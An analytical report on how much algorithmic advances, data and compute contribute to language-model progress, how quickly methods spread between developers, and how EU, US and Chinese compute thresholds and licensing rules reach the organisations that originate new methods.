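The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much worse it gets. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, rotary position embeddings gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44 over the original way of encoding position. Moving the normalisation step before attention gave a gain of 1.87, and using AdamW instead of a simpler optimiser gave 1.67. A newer activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each unit responds, gave 1.17. The choice of schedule for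 the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

Such gains also do not multiply when developers combine them. The team reverted four components at once to recreate an early Transformer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the early one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Reverting components one at a time overstates their value when they suit one another, because an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in the model it came from.

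Since the small improvements fell far short of 22,000, the team looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute. They assumed that no model could get its loss below 1.9. The loss above that floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is compute.

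To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Dividing by C gives

gain ∝ C^0.39,

so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time its training compute grows tenfold. The fitted curves put the gain at about 77 for the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017.

The Chinchilla correction to the scaling rule also became more valuable as computing power grew. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, its gain over the earlier rule is only a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP but 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, roughly the level notable models had reached by 2023.

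Extending all the results to that level gives a total gain of about 3,360. Moving from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by the old scaling rule accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each one's share of the total is a ratio of logarithms:

ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86 / 8.12 = 72%

ln (352 × 3.7) / ln 3,360 = 7.17 / 8.12 = 88%

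The Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together for 88%.

Weighting methods by their measured gain greatly changes a count of origins. The Transformer, which came from Google, is one of 36 entries in Barnett's catalogue but supplies nearly three-quarters of the gain. The Chinchilla correction came from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. Most of the 12% not due to these two advances comes from mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of a large model process each token. Its share is based on an estimate from other studies that it doubles efficiency. Zhuiyi's rotary embeddings, the academic work on normalisation and the other small changes together contribute about 3%. Universities and smaller firms originated three in ten of the catalogued methods but contributed only a few per cent of the measured gain.

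It also changes how to interpret Barnett's test. A government that had imposed both caps in 2016 would have blocked about half of the methods but allowed the Transformer, the most important one.

The weighting is less useful for predicting who will make the next large advance, because it depends heavily on a single discovery in 2017. It also leaves out better data, systems techniques, reinforcement learning and everything invented since 2023, and it changes with the baseline. When Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models with LSTMs, the series seems to improve by 63% a year, even though the method stays the same. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same series shows a constant factor of two, with no growth.

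The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain. An earlier version of the study found a gain of more than 20,000-fold at about 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised it for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The revised version extrapolates to a lower level, but still about 100,000 times the compute of its largest LSTM run. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few researchers have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

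The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain under every such variation. The result for small computers is also more reliable, because it lies within the range of the experiments. At 10^16 FLOP, better methods gave a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that chips would make in ten years under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that they double in capability every two years.

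### Whether small experiments reveal large gains

A method that pays off mainly at scale might also be hard to recognise without a large computer. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, proposed a distinction that has become central to this dispute. Their compute-dependent methods are scale-dependent advances, including some that do harm on a small budget, while compute-independent methods help about equally at any scale. They estimated the gains mostly from published results:

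| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50 | dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11 | dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7 | dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | dependent |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.7 | independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | independent |
| FlashAttention | 1 | independent |

Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention has no training gain because its benefit is to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text.

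Henry Josephson, one of the team, argued in a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". He concluded that, because these advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, organisations with large computers have a big advantage in research and export controls should slow the discovery of major methods.

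Critics replied that the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all began in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP. One H100 at full speed could perform that many operations in about three hours. They argued that a small experiment can reveal a method even if it doesn't work equally well on small and large models, as long as researchers can predict the large result from the small one.

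Sanderson and colleagues' own figures support the critics on the Transformer. They estimated its gain from the translation tests in the original 2017 paper, where the smaller Transformer needed 3.3×10^18 FLOP and the best comparable rival needed 7.7×10^19. The inventors could therefore see a more than 20-fold saving on their single machine. Sanderson and colleagues also accept that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments. They classify methods by the scale at which the main benefits appear, so Josephson's conclusion about discovery does not follow from their classification.

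Multi-query attention is even weaker evidence that advances need a lot of computing power. Each attention head in a Transformer normally stores its own record of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one record, which divides the memory needed for it by the number of heads. This saving can be calculated on paper. In the original tests, which used a small model, the time to produce each token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

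Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments, on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention had a gain of 0.67 on the smaller model and 0.93 on the larger, while sparse attention went from 0.52 to 0.96. A gain below 1 means that a method wasted compute. The team took the increases as the expected pattern, but neither method reached a gain of 1, and two model sizes are too few to show a trend. At the larger size, the team also reported a lower loss for both methods than for the baseline, which by its own definition should have produced gains above 1.

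The methods classed as compute-independent don't fit the pattern either. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.5 on the smaller model but only 1.8 on the larger. The experiments also left out the two most important cases, mixture of experts and a comparison of the Transformer with an older design.

The better evidence for scale-dependence therefore comes from Gundlach and colleagues, and it partly supports the critics. They measured how differently the Transformer and the LSTM scale in three days, using eight chips of a 2017 design. Unlike the inventors of a new method, they already knew which method to test. But their work shows that a careful team can detect an advantage that grows with scale without using a large computer. OpenAI similarly predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its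 compute.

The Chinchilla correction is a better example for Josephson. Developers followed the mistaken rule for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, suggests this was because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and because exposing it required many expensive runs. But later researchers traced part of the error to choices that someone with a small computer could have noticed, such as leaving some parameters out of the count.

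Josephson answered the argument that researchers can extrapolate from small runs by pointing out that what a leading company calls a small experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get. Extrapolation can also fail. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The Transformer and mixture of experts may also make small tests seem more reliable than they are, because a 20-fold gain is much easier to spot in a small test than a 1.1-fold gain, which can easily be mistaken for noise.

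Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that most past gains in pretraining depended on scale, and suggests that Gundlach and colleagues underestimate the gain from mixture of experts, which they put at twofold. It cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The studies differ on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

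Forethought concludes that a firm limit on the size of training runs would last longer than MIRI's researchers expect, because much of the apparent progress would stop if compute stopped growing. That weakens the case for a research ban. Forethought also concludes that governments would struggle with Plan A's approach of holding back methods while letting compute grow. On 2026 hardware, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers with that hardware could hardly overlook it.

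Both lessons assume that future advances will resemble the Transformer. The lesson about Plan A also concerns discovery more than use, and Plan A's inspectors could still ban a method in the monitored data centres after somebody found it. The lesson about training limits matters more for choosing between the positions on regulation. But it would be wrong if most of the recent gains came from something that also works on small computers, and that something may be better data.

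### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because a model's loss on one collection of text is a poor predictor of its loss on another. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) avoided this problem by scoring models on ten sets of fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice.

Patel and Han chose a public model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each. At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase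 in compute and the change in recipe to a 3.7-fold increase.

The two factors overlap, so multiplying them (12 by 3.7, or about 44) overstates the total gain. Patel and Han estimate the joint gain at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The small changes to the Transformer likewise yield less together than the sum of their separate gains.

Their result is compatible with the Transformer's 72% share, because their comparison starts in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard. The forum post on algorithmic progress estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer amount to perhaps tenfold. It also breaks down the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73 over seven years. Its rough guess is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better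 data. The post's author has no experience of training language models, but the guess is consistent with Patel and Han's conclusion that data contributed more than the learning method.

Data may not matter as much for the largest models. A small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity. A large model can absorb far more, so strict filtering may leave it training repeatedly on the same text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If this also holds for frontier models, the gain from filtering shrinks with scale while the gain from the Transformer grows.

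The experiments also miss much of the value of the newer recipes. Patel and Han suggest that work on models contributed mainly by letting developers use more compute. Without better normalisation, memory-saving attention and ways of sharing work among chips, many large runs would have failed or been impractically slow. A test at 10^19 FLOP has none of those problems, so it doesn't measure the value of solving them.

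Millidge (2025) made a broader version of the argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He attributed even some of reinforcement learning's success to data, because better pretraining had produced models good enough to earn some reward from the start. But he also saw signs, including Muon and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, that architecture and optimisers were becoming more important again.

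Improving data takes a different mix of resources from inventing an architecture. A team can test a new filter by training small models on the filtered and unfiltered text, as Patel and Han did. A hardware cap would hardly affect such work. But other kinds of data are expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the environments in which their models are trained on tasks. When a developer trains a small model on text generated by a large one, the small model's training compute understates the compute needed to produce its abilities, because somebody first had to train the large one.

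### Finding, validating and exploiting an advance

Researchers can find an advance with very little compute. Eight H100s are enough for half of the advances in Barnett's catalogue, and renting them would cost $16 an hour at $2 per chip. For now, rules that cover only large computers cannot prevent most such discoveries, because a rule strict enough to do so would have to cover machines in ordinary university laboratories. Discovery may come to need more compute if researchers have already found the methods that stand out in small tests, but this is a guess about methods nobody has seen.

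Validation takes much more computing power than discovery, and the amount depends on what could go wrong. Moonshot didn't discover that some parameters kept growing under the Muon optimiser until it tried Muon on larger models, and DeepSeek didn't find the instability in hyper-connections until it stacked many layers. The companies' budgets suggest that this kind of testing and the ideas that fail it account for a large part of research spending. A limit on hardware would therefore slow validation more than discovery.

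Companies other than the richest could still validate an advance. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year and Zhipu $216 million, each less than a twentieth of OpenAI's spending. Both released models that other developers take seriously. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies with more compute are generally better placed to innovate, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling rules and reasoning models. But a company short of compute has a reason to try risky ideas that save it, and has less to lose if they fail than a developer with a much larger training run. DeepSeek produced multi-head latent attention and GRPO, a widely used method for reinforcement learning, with far less hardware than its American rivals.

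Large computers matter most for exploiting an advance. By the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a developer with 100 times the compute gains about six times as much from switching to the Transformer, in addition to the direct benefit of the extra chips. Reasoning training is probably similar. It can reward a model only when the model solves a problem, so it would have been largely wasted on a model like GPT-2, which could solve few. For methods like these, a regulator that monitors large computers can let the idea circulate and still limit what most people can do with it.

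That doesn't work for a method whose gain is the same at every scale. Muon roughly halves the compute needed to train a model of any size in the range Moonshot tested, so a hidden project benefits in the same proportion as a frontier developer.

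## How fast advances spread between organisations

A hidden project could benefit from Muon only because Muon's inventors published it. If they had kept it secret, a government that regulated them could have controlled who used it, at least until somebody else learned or rediscovered it. A rule that reaches only the originator of an advance therefore works for about as long as others take to catch up. For leading language models, that has recently been a few months.

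### How methods and capabilities get out

Publication makes a method available to everyone at once, but the delay before anyone uses it varies widely. Moonshot reported large-scale tests of Muon within months of Jordan's group describing the optimiser, while warp specialisation took ten years to get from Stanford to DeepSeek-V3. Publication also helps the companies with the most compute, which, as Epoch AI points out, still follow the academic literature and can copy smaller rivals, especially those that release open models.

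Staff who change employers can take unpublished methods with them. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) thought this had become the main way that efficiency improvements spread, because the leading companies had become reluctant to publish. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, for example, although outsiders can't tell which ideas went with them. Higher pay draws researchers towards the leading companies. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

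An open-weight release gives everyone a trained model and reveals its architecture. DeepSeek used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models to make small reasoning models without having to pretrain them. But developers usually withhold other details of how they made their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If better data accounts for most recent gains, these releases leave out much of what a rival would want to know.

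Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough for other organisations to reproduce it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after the first one did. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information about the method. Several companies likewise followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. Rivals knew from o1 that experiments on reasoning training, previously one risky idea among many, were worth funding.

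A company can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, whereas about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability. The size of the model being trained limits how much it can learn. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Distillation passes on a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it, so a rule that kept training methods secret would not prevent it.

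Theft is the hardest channel to assess because victims may not notice it or may prefer not to announce it, so nobody knows how much it has contributed to the spread of methods. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors or governments might steal a model's parameters and so gain its capabilities without paying to train it. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres.

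### Measured lags

Researchers can rarely find out when a company learned a method, so they measure how long its rivals take to match its results. Most of these studies compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open-weight model's parameters became public. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's first preview of o1. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out in November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

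Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It calculated the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average was six months if the open model had to score higher outright. For 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

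Open models tend to lag further behind on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is about twice as large on eight benchmarks with secret questions as on nine public ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them more heavily to the public tests. Governments care particularly about hacking, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, in this area. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for its successor, GLM-5.3.

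| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, overall score, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, overall score, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

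A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The true lag is probably longer than these comparisons suggest, because they leave out models that the leading companies have not released.

All these figures measure capabilities, and a rival may match a capability without learning the method behind it. Release dates give some indication of whether it did. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, even for a company that knows what to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Unless Moonshot only trained an existing model further, it must have chosen most of its methods before Fable 5.1 was public. In that case, a rule that stopped Anthropic from releasing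 Fable 5.1 would have made little difference to Kimi.

### More developers catch up, and the leaders move on

Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of what happens when training gets cheaper. A developer's investment i buys an amount of compute f_h(i), which depends on the price of chips. The developer's methods turn that compute into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better methods have two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys higher performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Almost anyone could then afford the 2017 result, but a company with a large budget could do far better.

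Suppose a new capability takes 10^26 FLOP and methods improve threefold a year. A large developer with that much compute gets the capability immediately. A company with 10^25 FLOP gets it after 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3), and a research group with 10^23 FLOP after 6.3 years. By the time the company gets it, the large developer can train a model that would originally have taken 10^27 FLOP, so it is still ahead by a factor of ten. In practice the leaders also increase their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes these models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

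Followers have caught up much faster than this example suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8×10^24 FLOP and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6×10^25, about 11 times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150. Over that period, methods improving threefold a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7, and even tenfold yearly progress would have cut it by a factor of about 3. Progress at those rates would leave a factor of about four to seven in the compute gap unexplained.

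The basic model leaves out distillation and open weights because it assumes that developers have only the models they train themselves. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold, which would be enough to explain most of the difference. But Moonshot may also have had better methods than OpenAI or tuned its model more closely to the benchmarks, and the estimate for GPT-5 may be too high.

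In the model, the developers with the largest computers usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, which is a reason to regulate them. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make these developers test for such capabilities and share the results, so that others can prepare defences before the capabilities spread. A lag of four months leaves far less time to prepare than the 2.1 years in the example.

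Once a weaker model is capable enough to do harm, it can do so even if leading developers have better ones. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, which is behind the frontier, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. Defenders can use stronger models to find flaws first, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that stronger models can provide a defence in every field. In biology, for instance, even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

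### Whether secrecy keeps an advance in one place

Leading American companies publish much less than they used to. In 2019, OpenAI described the architecture, data and training methods of GPT-2. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this information, and Pilz and colleagues noted that by then frontier developers were reluctant to share even basic details. Such secrecy has since become normal, and most of the notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. DeepSeek and Moonshot still describe their methods at length, so the companies furthest ahead are the most secretive.

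Pilz and colleagues concluded that advances were becoming concentrated at the frontier developers and reached others only through leaks or independent discovery. The history of reasoning models suggests that this concentration may not last long. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek found a way to get similar results and published it with R1, where every other developer could read it. This kind of secrecy ends once one developer matches the results and publishes its method, and companies that are behind have less reason to keep their methods secret.

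Secrecy makes catching up more expensive. Epoch AI takes the large experiment budgets of MiniMax and Zhipu as a sign that they can't simply copy what works. A method that needs a very large computer to validate might stay exclusive for longer, because fewer rivals could afford to rediscover it.

Keeping a whole model secret slows the spread of a method more than keeping only its recipe secret. Rivals knew that reasoning training worked because they could use o1, and they can only distil a model they can query. If a company uses a new model solely for its own research, competitors may not know there is a new method to look for. They would have to rely on departing staff, theft or luck to learn of it. The short lags of the past few years come from models that companies sold to the public, so they are a poor guide to how fast a method would spread from one kept internal.

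### What secrecy does to regulators' knowledge

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, as well as test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

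METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on missing evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which a government would need to judge whether progress will slow by itself. The redactions suggest that Anthropic believes it knows useful things that its rivals don't. They are weak evidence that it does, because a company has good commercial reasons to cut material when in doubt.

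Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a public version can mislead even when it is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. After reading the private version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed that threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

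A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full METR assessment. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), arguing that commercial sensitivity may justify keeping the material from the public but not from a committee that would read it in confidence. The chair asked for the material by 11 December.

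Secrecy may therefore hinder regulators more than rivals. A competitor can hire Anthropic's staff, query its models and run experiments until something works, while a parliamentary committee can only ask the company for information. Testing finished models fills only part of the gap, because a test shows what a model can do but little about how its developer built it. Testing has also depended on the companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model for British testing. According to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a ministerial answer of 3 December, AISI maintains a strong relationship with Anthropic and continues to test the most capable models before their release.

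Legislators could require confidential access instead of requesting it. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A company-based rule could make such access routine for every large developer. Regulators would then see new methods before most competitors did, but each official who read about them could also leak them.

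## Whether compute thresholds and licences reach the originators

A regulator can demand confidential access only from an organisation that some law covers. The main AI laws as of December 2026 cover developers that train very large models and companies that offer AI services to the public. An organisation that originates a better method comes under these laws only if it also trains such a model or offers such a service, and none of them forbids anyone to look for better methods. Better methods keep reducing the compute that a leading model needs, and Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below California's threshold.

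### The European Union

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses, under rules that have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document how it built the model, give information about it to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models under a free licence only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

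Above 10^25 FLOP, Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider, even of an open model, then has to:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

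The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because of its test results or number of users. It can change the threshold without a new law when better algorithms or hardware make the old one outdated. No American state has given its regulators this power over a compute threshold.

The Act mostly exempts research. Article 2 excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore invent an optimiser and test it on a thousand unreleased models without having to report any of them to the Commission.

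It is less clear whether the Act covers models used only internally. According to its preamble, the duties don't apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Suppose a developer keeps its best model private and uses it to find training methods for the models it sells. The developer could call this internal research, and the Commission could answer that the research is essential to its products. The outcome would decide whether the Act covers the model most likely to produce new methods.

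Developers of models that the Act does cover must document their training techniques and main design choices, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see this documentation. European officials can therefore learn about a method that a large developer has kept from the public, but they can't stop the developer from using it unless the resulting model poses a risk.

### California, New York and Illinois

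California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

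Every frontier developer must publish basic information, such as intended uses, when it releases a new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not punish certain employees for raising safety concerns. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

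*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that describes the reasoning behind SB 53, argues that regulators would risk locking in bad rules if they acted too early. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that officials can check, which leaves developers free to use any training method. The internal-use summaries come closest to covering research, since a model that runs experiments is in internal use, but they concern catastrophic risk and need not describe what the experiments found.

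The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. A state department must instead recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. The compute threshold loses force each year, but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt any update.

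New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million, which would have reached some developers who cheaply copy a large model's abilities. Amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The act exempts universities engaged in academic research. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the two states with Illinois, notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

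California may soon go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and emergency power to shut down a model. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would be the first American rule to limit a way of doing AI research. People would still be free to invent methods, and the legislature has not passed the proposal.

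### The federal government's classified test

Congress had not overridden the state laws by mid-November 2026, when Newsom was still complaining that the federal government had created no meaningful oversight. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In August 2026, a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting for a committee to take it up. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the bill's supporters wanted to add rules on containing models.

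The US government has meanwhile built a scheme that doesn't rely on compute. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs national security agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. If a model passes a secret threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before releasing it to selected partners. The scheme is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the resulting framework as a licensing system in practice, although the administration had not published it and outsiders could not tell which models it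 covered.

A capability test stays effective when training needs less compute. If a better method lets a developer build an expert hacking model with a tenth of the compute, the test still detects that ability. But the government has to wait for a finished model, and the test measures only one kind of danger. It also requires the developer's cooperation, which a foreign company or an independent researcher has little reason to give.

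### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are the nearest thing to a national licence. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before opening the service to the public.

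The standard that supports the assessment is mostly about content. A provider has people inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items from its training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 2,000 test questions about forbidden or harmful content. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must pass. A small model needs a filing as much as a large one, because the duty depends on the audience and not on compute.

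The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, and they encourage innovation in algorithms. Providers file an "algorithm", but the form mainly covers what the service does and how the provider controls its risks. Moonshot could test an optimiser without filing, but it must file to offer the public a chatbot trained with it. China's scheme covers more small developers than any of the others, but only when they offer a service to the public.

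### How fast a compute threshold erodes

A fixed threshold covers less capability every year because the compute needed for that capability falls. If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls g-fold a year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ · g^(−t).

Setting C(t) equal to C₀/10 gives the time for a tenfold fall:

t = 1 / log₁₀ g.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP will need 10^25 after 2.1 years. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then be ten times the compute needed for that capability. This result depends heavily on g, and the available estimates of g differ by a factor of 20.

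The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well models predicted standard texts with the compute and data used to train them, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which equals an efficiency gain of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers pretraining before reasoning models existed, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that has produced much of the recent gain.

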